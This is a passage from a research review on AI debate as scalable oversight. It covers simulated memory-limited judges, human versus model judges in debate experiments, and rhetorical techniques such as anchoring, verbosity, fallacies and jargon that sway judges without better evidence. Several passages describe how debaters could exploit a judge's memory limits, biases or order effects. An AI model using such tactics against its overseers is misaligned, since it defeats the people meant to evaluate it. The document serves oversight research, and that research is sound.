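Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer to such cases: X can learn to treat the problem as a whole instead of copying the split. But X learns from answers that the split produced, and if the split has lost the point of the question, X cannot recover it from those answers alone.

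Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise a more serious difficulty for the assumption that one person can judge each part correctly. In AI safety research, some parts will remain hard questions on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true. Voting is a poor remedy for expert disagreement, because nobody knows whether the majority is right more than half the time.

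Combining judgements can go wrong even when each one is sound. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be close to 10% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way to handle this.

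A small memory makes shared assumptions harder to detect. A worker who combines three papers into a one-chunk summary will probably leave out their assumptions, so nobody higher up can see when two summaries rest on the same one. Checking 1,000 papers directly would mean comparing 499,500 pairs, and Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. They suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new papers, then testing whether another AI can predict the original conclusions from those alone. Ten papers would leave only 45 pairs to compare.

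## How would one build a simulated judge with these limits?

A researcher could build the judge from CHREST itself, which has a strictly limited memory but can't understand an argument. Another option is a language model with a very small store, which can follow an argument but has nothing like a human memory limit. The researcher could also train a model on records of human choices, but it would have only the limits that show up in those choices.

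| Design | What it fixes | What the researcher still decides |
|---|---|---|
| CHREST reading hand-coded arguments | Size of the store, what drops out of it, learning times | What the judge already knows, how to code the arguments, what to learn, how to reach a verdict |
| Language model with a three-item store | Number of items it may pass on | Length of an item, the instructions, which model to use, how to keep out what it already knows |
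| Model fitted to human choices | Nothing about memory directly | Whose choices to use, on which tasks, and how much of a person's record the model sees |

### CHREST with arguments coded by hand

CHREST can scan text. As Lane and colleagues explain, it starts from single letters and soon treats whole words as units. But it can't detect when one sentence undermines another, so a person would have to rewrite each turn as short statements, such as "road, closed, six months", and label each one with its speaker and the earlier statement it answers. The program could then run the loop below. Asterisks mark the lines that CHREST does not supply.

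```
load the chunks the judge already knows                *
for each turn of the debate:
    advance the clock by the time the turn takes to read   *
    read the turn as a list of coded statements        *
    for each statement:
        recognise the largest known chunk that fits it
        enter that chunk in the store
        if the store now holds more than three chunks:
            remove the oldest, but never the largest
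    while eight seconds of this turn remain:
        choose something to learn                      *
        learn it, and update the store
give a verdict from the chunks left in the store       *
```

The coder has a lot of influence, because labeling one statement as an answer to another is part of the judge's work.

CHREST can learn, but it has no rule for what to learn from a debate. In chess, Gobet and Simon assume that players look at whichever region of the board offers more information and learn something there. A simulated judge might learn each new statement, or link each answer to the claim it answers, and the choice can change the verdict.

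The largest gap is in reaching a verdict, since CHREST has no mechanism for choosing under uncertainty. Gobet and Simon suggested basing one on signal detection theory, in which a person accepts a claim when the evidence passes a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, if accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge should accept only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true. Gobet and Simon expected people to differ substantially in how they trade off the two kinds of mistake, so two judges with identical memories could reach opposite verdicts.

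The closest thing to a verdict rule in the CHREST family is how CHUMP, the chess-playing variant, chooses moves. It scores a move by combining the number of recognised patterns that favour it with how often each pattern has occurred with that move. A debate version could count each chunk left in the store as a vote for one side, giving more weight to kinds of argument that had usually been right before. Debaters trained against this judge would probably learn to imitate the arguments that had won in the past, whether or not their own were sound.

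### Six turns in 151 seconds

Suppose a debate has six turns of 100 words each. People silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-speed studies, so the judge reads all 600 words in 151 seconds, or about 25 seconds per turn. If each new chunk takes eight seconds to learn, the judge can learn at most 18 chunks in the debate, or three per turn.

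That maximum assumes the judge can keep reading while it learns. If it has to stop reading to learn each chunk, 18 chunks would add 144 seconds and nearly double the total time. This hardly matters in chess, because the board stays in view while the program learns, but for text a researcher has to choose between these assumptions. Listening gives the judge more time than reading. The recordings that Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) used for a memory experiment, described below, ran at about 160 words a minute. At that speed, the same debate would last 225 seconds, which leaves time for 28 chunks.

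In an invented debate, Alice argues that new traffic lights made a junction safer, and Bob argues, correctly, that they made no difference. To keep the example simple, each turn contains one statement that matters. CHREST's store can point only to chunks the judge has already learned, so the judge spends eight seconds of each turn learning the new statement as a chunk, and learns nothing else. Alice wins if the store ends up with any of her statements without an answer to it. Otherwise Bob wins.

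| Turn | Statement | Parts | Store afterwards | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: after the lights went in, accidents fell by 60% | 4 | 1 | |
| 2 | Bob: the road was closed for six months of that year | 3 | 1, 2 | |
| 3 | Alice: drivers say they feel safer | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | |
| 4 | Bob: the council surveyed only supporters of the lights | 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Alice: accidents fell in other towns with these lights | 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 3 |
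| 6 | Bob: those towns also lowered their speed limits | 3 | 1, 5, 6 | 4 |

Bob answers every point but loses, because the judge still has Alice's accident figures and has lost the reason to distrust them. Statement 1 stays throughout because it is the largest chunk, while Bob's answer to it drops out at turn 4. The answer is still in long-term memory, so the program would recognise it if Bob said it again, but the loop never retrieves it. If Bob repeated statement 2 along with statement 6 in his last turn, he would win. Debaters trained against this judge would probably learn to repeat themselves, and Alice could do this too.

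The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Left in the store | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 5, 6 | Alice |
| Store of four chunks | 1, 4, 5, 6 | Alice |
| Store of five chunks | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Alice |
| No protection for the largest chunk | 4, 5, 6 | Bob |
| Coder gives statement 2 five parts instead of three | 2, 5, 6 | Bob |
| Judge joins statements 1 and 2 into one chunk at turn 2 | 1 with 2, 5, 6 | Bob |

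Enlarging the store to four or even five chunks doesn't save Bob's answer, but coding his sentence with two more details does, and so does one extra learning step, for which the judge has plenty of time. One invented debate can't show how often this would happen. The example also allows more time per statement than usual, since 100 words usually contain several statements. With four per turn there would be 24, and turning just 18 of them into chunks would take all the judge's time. Still, a researcher who reported only "a store of three" would leave out the choices that decided this debate.

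### A language model that may keep only three items

A language model would remove the need for hand coding. The program would give the model one sentence along with the three items in its store, and the model would return a new list of at most three. The program would discard everything else and move on to the next sentence. After the last sentence, the program would make a fresh call, giving the model only the question and the items left in the store, and the model would return the verdict. If the sentences average 20 words, a 600-word debate would take 31 calls.

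The store is necessary because language models remember far more than people do. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated 20, the longest list tested. Telling a model to act like a participant in a psychology experiment made no difference on this task, and reminding it that people have limited memories made only a few models more humanlike.

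When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 people's answers on the digit task, including their mistakes, its scores on that task became more human-like. Answers from a word-recognition task did not have this effect on its digit scores. A researcher therefore can't expect that putting records of people forgetting numbers in a model's instructions will make it judge debates with a human memory.

Wang and colleagues' own solution, a program called Compactor, is the published method most similar to this design. It gives a model a store with four labelled entries. The model receives the whole text and can write, overwrite or delete entries. In a separate call, it answers questions from the entries alone. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of the model's scores with the spread of people's scores, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. For one small model, the store raised similarity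 on the digit task by 0.61.

The scores became more human-like, but the mistakes did not. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Compactor did so 94% of the time, because it often stopped partway through the list.

A research note by scandukuri, *Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?*, compares Compactor's answers with those of individual people. At 52 positions where a person had typed the wrong digit or stopped early, Compactor did the same thing four times. A simple statistical model with no knowledge of language built in did so seven times. These counts are too small to show which is better, but both missed most of the errors.

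*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, by Leong and colleagues, used material closer to a debate. They played 201 adults short passages about invented things such as fruits and fabrics, then asked questions that could have several correct answers. People got 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Restating each fact raised this by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2 points. Several simulators with small memory stores, chosen from 27 models with various settings, came close to all three figures.

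Random forgetting matched these figures best. The model listed up to 12 statements worth remembering, and the program kept four of them at random. Letting the model choose which four to keep worked no better. In the invented debate, random forgetting would sometimes keep statement 2 and sometimes drop it, so the researcher would have to run the judge many times and report how often each side won.

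None of the simulators matched people on which questions were hard. People often accepted plausible statements that the passage had never made, which Leong and colleagues call misremembering, whereas most models just failed to select true ones, which they call forgetting.

### How information gets around the store

A memory store limits a judge only if everything the judge uses passes through it. Leakage, which is information that reaches the verdict some other way, is hard to prevent in language models.

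Compactor's design allows one kind of leakage, because the model sees the whole text before it writes its entries. A judge built this way could work out the winner with perfect memory of the debate, then store only "Bob's first answer is decisive". That entry would fit within the memory limit, so the limit would not affect the judging. Reading one sentence at a time prevents this, which is the main reason to prefer it despite the extra model calls.

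A model can also get around a limit on the number of items by making each item large. "Alice's accident figures are unreliable because the road was closed" contains both Alice's claim and Bob's answer in ten words. CHREST would need eight seconds to join those two, but a language model can do it in a single call, with no time penalty unless the researcher imposes one. Leong and colleagues capped Compactor's entries at 15 words each, which would still allow this sentence. A cap on words is a poor substitute for a cap on chunks, but chunks are hard to count in prose.

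The model's training is harder to deal with. Even if the judge has lost Bob's point about the road closure, a language model might still infer that something other than the lights could explain a 60% fall, because its training data included many reports that made this mistake. If the question concerns a real junction, the training data might even have included the answer. On questions about Wikipedia passages, Compactor's store made no difference to how closely Claude Opus 4.6's scores matched people's. This could be because Wang and colleagues did not limit the length of entries, or because the model's training data probably included Wikipedia.

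Inventing the facts, as Leong and colleagues did, stops the judge from relying on specific prior knowledge but not on general habits of reasoning. A researcher can at least measure this reliance by asking the judge for a verdict while its memory store is empty. If the judge beats chance, some of its accuracy comes from something other than the store.

Even without leakage, the store restricts only what passes from one sentence to the next. Within a call, the model can compare everything in its input at once. If one long sentence gives five conditions that all affect one another, a language model may handle it easily, although Halford's participants did no better than chance on problems with five variables. To imitate that limit, the researcher would have to split the sentence and allow only a few parts into each call, which brings back much of the hand coding.

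### Centaur and other models fitted to human choices

In Irving and colleagues' original plan for debate, a second model learns to predict the judge's verdicts, which is a version of the fitted design. The most ambitious recent example outside debate is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduce in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and scored the model only on predicting what participants chose.

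Centaur predicted the responses of people it had not seen before better than existing psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its published scores imply that it gave people's actual responses a geometric average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of its training.

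None of this shows that Centaur's memory is like a human's. Its training data included digit-recall experiments, but O'Grady (2025) reports in the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that critics got it to recall up to 256 digits. Jeffrey Bowers, who was one of those critics, and his colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that even the most basic limits of human cognition do not constrain Centaur.

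Predicting choices is also easier than making them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person choosing between two slot machines. One machine pays better for 50 rounds, then the other does. A program that always repeats the person's last choice will predict nearly every round correctly, but it will never switch machines when it plays on its own.

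Centaur had a similar problem. It predicted choices well in this kind of task, but when it played by itself, some runs never adapted after the payouts changed. It also made far more mistakes than people do on a card-sorting test outside its training. In their own tests of Centaur playing by itself, Binz and colleagues had found human-like behaviour. In one slot-machine task, its average winnings were close to people's, at 54.1 points against 52.8. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that people explored more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur did not. A simulated judge has to give a verdict on a new debate without first seeing what a person decided, so the tests that matter for it are those where the model plays by itself.

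Another test suggests that Centaur's predictions sometimes depend little on the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have answered "J" every time, but Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychological models did on all four tasks. It did best with the original instructions, so they had some effect, but it seems to rely heavily on patterns in the sequence of answers. A judge model trained the same way might learn that a certain person tends to side with whoever speaks last, and predict that person's verdicts without weighing the arguments.

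*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanisms. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur performs only one task, completing stories about experiments. Centaur could still serve as a stand-in. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. But researchers can't use Centaur for the experiment that makes a capacity-limited judge worth building, because it has no setting for changing its memory capacity from three chunks to four.

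A fitted model could still help fill in the missing lines of the CHREST loop. Binz and colleagues give an example close to judging, in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, and found cases where people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the resulting simple rule predicted choices as well as Centaur did. With a few thousand human verdicts on debates, a researcher might find a verdict rule for CHREST in the same way. Centaur's existing data are no substitute, because they mostly cover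 learning and decision-making tasks and come largely from Western, educated participants.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what a human evaluator believed about the AI's behaviour and using that to interpret the evaluator's feedback, rather than replacing the evaluator with a model. If a judge sided with Alice only because they had forgotten about the road closure, such a model could in principle recover what they would have wanted had they remembered. The proposal is preliminary, and it needs an accurate account of what people forget, which the memory simulators do not yet provide.

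### Letting the judge look back

All the judges so far read or hear the debate once, so they can use at most three chunks in reaching a verdict, plus anything they learned along the way. Most real judges have a transcript. If the simulated judge has one too, the limit applies to each comparison it makes rather than to the verdict as a whole.

In the invented debate, a transcript would be enough to keep Bob from losing, because the judge needs to hold only statements 1 and 2 in memory at once to see whether he answered Alice's first point. At 25 seconds per turn, a judge with ten minutes could read the debate once and then reread 17 turns. The difficulty is knowing which ones to reread, since the judge in the example has no sign that anything is missing.

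In CHREST, the largest chunk in the store guides the eye, which might help here. If the judge had learned that claims usually come with answers, holding Alice's claim could send it back to the transcript to look for Bob's reply. Gobet and Simon note that cues in the environment can lead a person back to chunks they have already learned, making their short-term capacity look larger than it is. A transcript heading such as "Bob on the accident figures" would be one such cue. Nobody has worked out either mechanism for arguments, so the researcher would have to add another starred line to the loop, specifying when and where to look back.

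If the judge is a language model, the program could return one requested sentence at a time and count the reading time against the judge's time limit. Otherwise, the judge could reread the transcript any number of times, and the memory store would limit very little except single comparisons that need more than three items.

The available memory data fit only a simulated judge that has no transcript. Leong and colleagues' participants heard each passage once, and Wang and colleagues took the text away before asking questions about it. A researcher who tuned a simulated judge to match those participants and then gave it a transcript would have to assume how people search one, which neither experiment measured.

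## How closely do the simulated judges now in use match real ones?

None of the simulated judges in the best-known debate experiments has a human-like memory limit. Researchers instead weaken the judge by choosing a less capable model, hiding a text from it, or telling it to believe something false. Three of the experiments below also used human judges, so their results show how closely each kind of stand-in resembles a person.

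### Four ways to represent a limited judge

The simplest way to simulate a human judge is to use a weaker model than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides and mostly used older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, as judges. On mathematics and logic questions, the judges had the same information as the debaters, so they were weaker only in ability.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues hid information from the judge instead in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) and argued over a question about it, which the judge had to answer without reading the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. This method works even when the judge and the debaters are copies of the same model.

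A third method is to write into the model's instructions a belief or a whole persona, such as an older person from a rural area who doubts that vaccines work.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, reduce the overseer to a skill rating like those of chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

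An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in 11. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a particular oversight task stays flat below some level of general ability, rises in a straight line, then levels off. In debates over questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. That is encouraging for oversight, but Engels and colleagues estimate that overseeing a system 400 points ahead in general ability would succeed only 51.7% of the time in debate, even with intermediate models to bridge the gap, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

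A rating predicts how often a judge will be right, but not which debates the judge will get wrong. A judge who never knew that a road was closed could have the same rating as one who heard it was closed and forgot, but a transcript would help only the second.

### Ninety-two people and eight models

Carro and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and current models. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of specific claims for each. One pair concerns policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true claim is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the flights weren't viable.

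Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific claims, read just one debate or consultancy about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

The study includes 507 human judgements from five experiments, but its main result on debate comes from 92 people. Before the debate, 41.3% of them chose the true claim, and afterwards 57.6% did. Nineteen people switched to the true claim and four switched away from it.

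With only 92 judges, a final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so it is not clear that debate brought them above chance. The direction of the switches is better evidence. If everyone had guessed again after reading, about 27 people would have corrected themselves. About 19 would have given up a right answer, but only four people did so.

Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 other people, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, but 58.4% is not significantly above chance.

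Majority votes among groups of three human judges were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy hardly changed, but they became more confident.

The models' results varied much more. The table shows judges who received no instructions about what to believe.

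| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

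The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. This is a fair summary of how judgements changed, except for GPT-5.2's, but it doesn't cover final accuracy. After the debate, all the models except Gemma were still more accurate than the people. Gemini 3 Flash would be the best choice for accurate verdicts on these questions, but it would be a poor guide to how people respond to a debate.

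The order of the arguments, rather than overload, explains most of Gemma's fall. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. A judge who simply forgot the start of a debate would tend to favour whoever spoke last instead. In their own debates, Khan and colleagues found very little order bias in people.

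Carro and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The facts behind the true claims were probably in the models' training data, so the models had less to learn from a debate. The commercial models were close in ability to the debater, while debate is meant for much weaker judges. No outside expert checked the claims. The questions were hard because they were unfamiliar, not because they took many steps to answer. This last point matters most for a memory limit, because a question with few steps requires little memory.

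### Beliefs that a model acts out

Because the models answered so many questions correctly before debate, Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which they assigned each model judge a true or a false general belief. The human judges had come with their own beliefs. The next table shows each group's accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
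| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Neither human group's change is significant by itself after correction for the number of tests, and people with false beliefs still ended below chance. But people moved much further from a false belief than most of the models did. In a separate experiment with one person and two models in each discussion, human judges with true beliefs outscored those with false ones by 27 to 32 percentage points. The gap among model judges was 62 to 66 points.

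GPT-5.2's results suggest why. With no assigned belief, it was right 90.4% of the time after a debate, so it could usually tell which side was correct. With an assigned false belief, it was right 5.6% of the time after debates on the same claims, presumably because it was answering in character. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have treated these two instructions as conflicting.

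The models' confidence ratings were also higher than people's. Before the debate, people with false beliefs rated their confidence in their answers at 61 out of 100 on average. The models in the table averaged between 77 and 96. People were mostly giving up a hunch about something they had barely heard of, and telling a model that it believes something doesn't reproduce such a weak belief.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, warned that using a language model as the judge probably limits how well an experiment reproduces human judgement, especially where the judge's prior beliefs matter.

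### Personas that outscore their originals

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks". GPT-4o argued both sides using reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

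Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the judge, using personas based on the participants' age, gender, education, location, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%.

Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. They may be right, but the human participants scored about 70%, and a good imitation of them should have scored about the same. The personas also didn't bring the model's verdicts closer to people's. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one.

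Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because there are only two possible verdicts and two judges who are both usually right will often pick the same one. If one judge is right 70.1% of the time and another 69.8%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 58% of debates. For the persona judges, the same calculation gives 61%. The personas agreed with people only about five percentage points more often than equally accurate judges with unrelated mistakes would have.

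A skill rating also doesn't show how often two judges agree. People and plain GPT-4o were right 70.1% and 69.8% of the time, which against the same debaters would put them less than three points apart on Engels and colleagues' scale. Yet they gave different verdicts in almost a third of debates.

Personas raised accuracy in this study, while assigned false beliefs nearly eliminated it in Carro and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model learned in training. The questions probably contributed too, since an assigned belief can settle some of them but not others. A judge who believes nobody has ever built a supersonic airliner must reject the claim about a ban on an existing market, but a judge who doubts that masks work could still go either way on whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones.

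### When neither judge knows the answer

People and models responded most alike in the oldest of the three comparisons, by Khan and colleagues. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly with no help and 88% after a debate, while model judges went from 48% to 76%. Both gained 28 percentage points, although the people were more accurate both before and after.

This is probably because neither could know the answer in advance. A model that scores 48% on two-way questions is guessing, so its later success has to come from the debate. Judges could also rely on genuine quotes. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes, leaving only arguments, model judges became less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such quotes, so their judges often had to choose between two confident accounts of the same event.

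The resemblance has limits. In consultancy, people reached 78% accuracy and models only 54%. The models also tended to be overconfident in their verdicts, while the people tended to be underconfident. These people were not typical, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges over several weeks and kept the 21 whose explanations and agreement with one another were best. Rahman and colleagues chose participants for their beliefs, and those participants were overconfident.

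Kenton and colleagues applied the hidden-text method to two more sets of questions, using only model judges. Debate again helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

This suggests that debate works best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own models and call the interpretation tentative. The human judges don't easily fit this pattern, because they gained the most even though they were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the commercial models were. A better explanation may be that lacking knowledge is different from being unable to follow an argument. The human judges lacked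 knowledge but could follow an argument, which is the situation debate was designed for. A very small model may know more about exascale computing than they did and still be unable to weigh one argument against another.

Another explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that judging a debate may be an unusual task for models, which developers train mainly to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it.

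### Evidence from simulated survey respondents

Social scientists have the same problem when they use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) examines whether a minimal description of a person can produce realistic answers.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compares simulated subjects with the volunteers that researchers recruit because they are easy to reach. These volunteers don't represent the population, but experiments on them often find the same effects. By the same reasoning, a simulated judge doesn't have to score the same as a person, as long as debate changes both scores by a similar amount. Khan and colleagues' simulated judges meet this standard, since debate raised their scores and people's by 28 points each. Claude Sonnet 4 fails it because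 its score fell by six points where people's rose by 16.

The same paper cites evidence that GPT-style models vary less than people in economic decisions and are sensitive to how a question is framed. A simulated judge that varies too little could hide that a debate works for most people but fails badly for some. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), a cognitive science study, also treats variability as a central difficulty. It describes earlier comparisons of models with people as mixed, with models reproducing some aspects of human thinking and diverging widely on others.

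Adding detail to a persona may not solve this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to make models faithful to individuals, which fits the agreement rates in Rahman and colleagues' study. In reviewing the field, *Item-Mean Surrogates* also doesn't count results from models alone as evidence that models can replace people, because there are no human results to compare them with. By that standard, Kenton and colleagues' experiments are informative about model judges but don't establish how human judges would perform. Kenton and colleagues say much the same and list the absence of people as a limitation of their study.

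According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), a simulated person's behaviour depends on the model and persona, and also on small choices such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the answer. Gemma's 40-point swing with the order of the arguments is an extreme case. A researcher who always put the true side first would have concluded that Gemma was a decent judge.

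*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) finds little consensus on what evidence would show that AI surrogates are valid for studying human behaviour. One modest use it describes is using simulations to suggest which hypotheses and study designs are worth testing on people.

That is sensible advice, but relying on simulated judges can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. A pilot study that used only Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge would have suggested that debate makes judges less accurate, and a researcher might have dropped debate before learning that it helps human judges.

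### What a weak model gets wrong about a limited person

The clearest problem is that a model can often answer correctly before it sees any arguments. Without assigned beliefs, Carro and colleagues' models started between 68% and 93% correct, while the people started at 41%. A model can therefore score well even if the arguments barely affect its answers, and it has less room to improve if they do. This makes debate look less useful than it is for people. Researchers can largely remove the problem by hiding a text from the judge or inventing the facts, but not when the question is about the real world.

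The second problem is memory. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured what judges remembered. But models did much better than people in Wang and colleagues' digit tests, so a debate of 600 to 900 words should put little strain on a model's memory.

Khan and colleagues' tests with longer debates are consistent with this. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge when they extended the debates to up to six rounds, but GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after two. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's inability to deliberate effectively. Nothing in the results shows that it had forgotten anything, though the drop may resemble a person losing track. They ran the human debates for only three rounds, so it is unclear whether people would have followed either pattern.

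We can't learn much about forgetting from the human results either. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because of badly chosen quotes. The judges were 88% accurate, so forgetting can't have caused many errors. The debates were short and the questions simple, which makes them a poor test for a memory limit of three or four chunks.

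Training a model on records of human judges might be one way to give it their limits. Khan and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-3.5 and 569 examples from earlier debates. The model became more accurate when trained on the correct answers and less accurate when trained on people's written reasoning. They measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether training on the written reasoning made the model more like a person or just less competent.

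In the invented debate about traffic lights, an ordinary language model would still have in its context the answer that the three-chunk judge lost from memory, and would probably side with Bob. A researcher who used a language model to set a safe length for debates might therefore choose one that suits the model but is too long for people.

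## Which human errors does a capacity limit leave out?

A capacity-limited judge goes wrong by losing things. People do that too, but they also misjudge things they remember perfectly well.

A detective story used in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the errors a capacity limit explains from those it leaves out. Eddie, a high-school quarterback, has vanished. His mother says she realised he was missing when she came home and found his packed lunch on the kitchen counter. But two classmates had already seen the lunch in his school locker, so she is lying. She has locked him in the TV room because she thinks football is dangerous. A judge who reads about the locker early in a debate, and forgets it before the mother's statement comes up, could miss the contradiction. A small memory is enough to explain that error.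 It could also explain why a judge remembers a rule but forgets one of its conditions.

Another judge might remember both facts and still clear the mother, perhaps because the judge can't believe a mother would do this, because an AI has called her innocent, or because her defender has dismissed the lunch as a "chain-of-custody discrepancy". A memory limit doesn't explain the error in any of these cases, and rereading the transcript wouldn't fix it. Beliefs alone can have a large effect. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a false general belief still ended below chance after a debate of at most 600 words.

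### Four ways to win without better evidence

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric could move human judges when the facts stayed the same. Two language models debated each of four stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person, chosen because many readers had suspected them. Each side described the scene, made its case and rebutted the other's. The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any. The judges had not read the stories.

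The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal, using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive
- verbosity
- logical fallacies
- jargon that added nothing of substance

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 in which a technique was applied to one side (four techniques × two sides × two versions), for a total of 68 debates.

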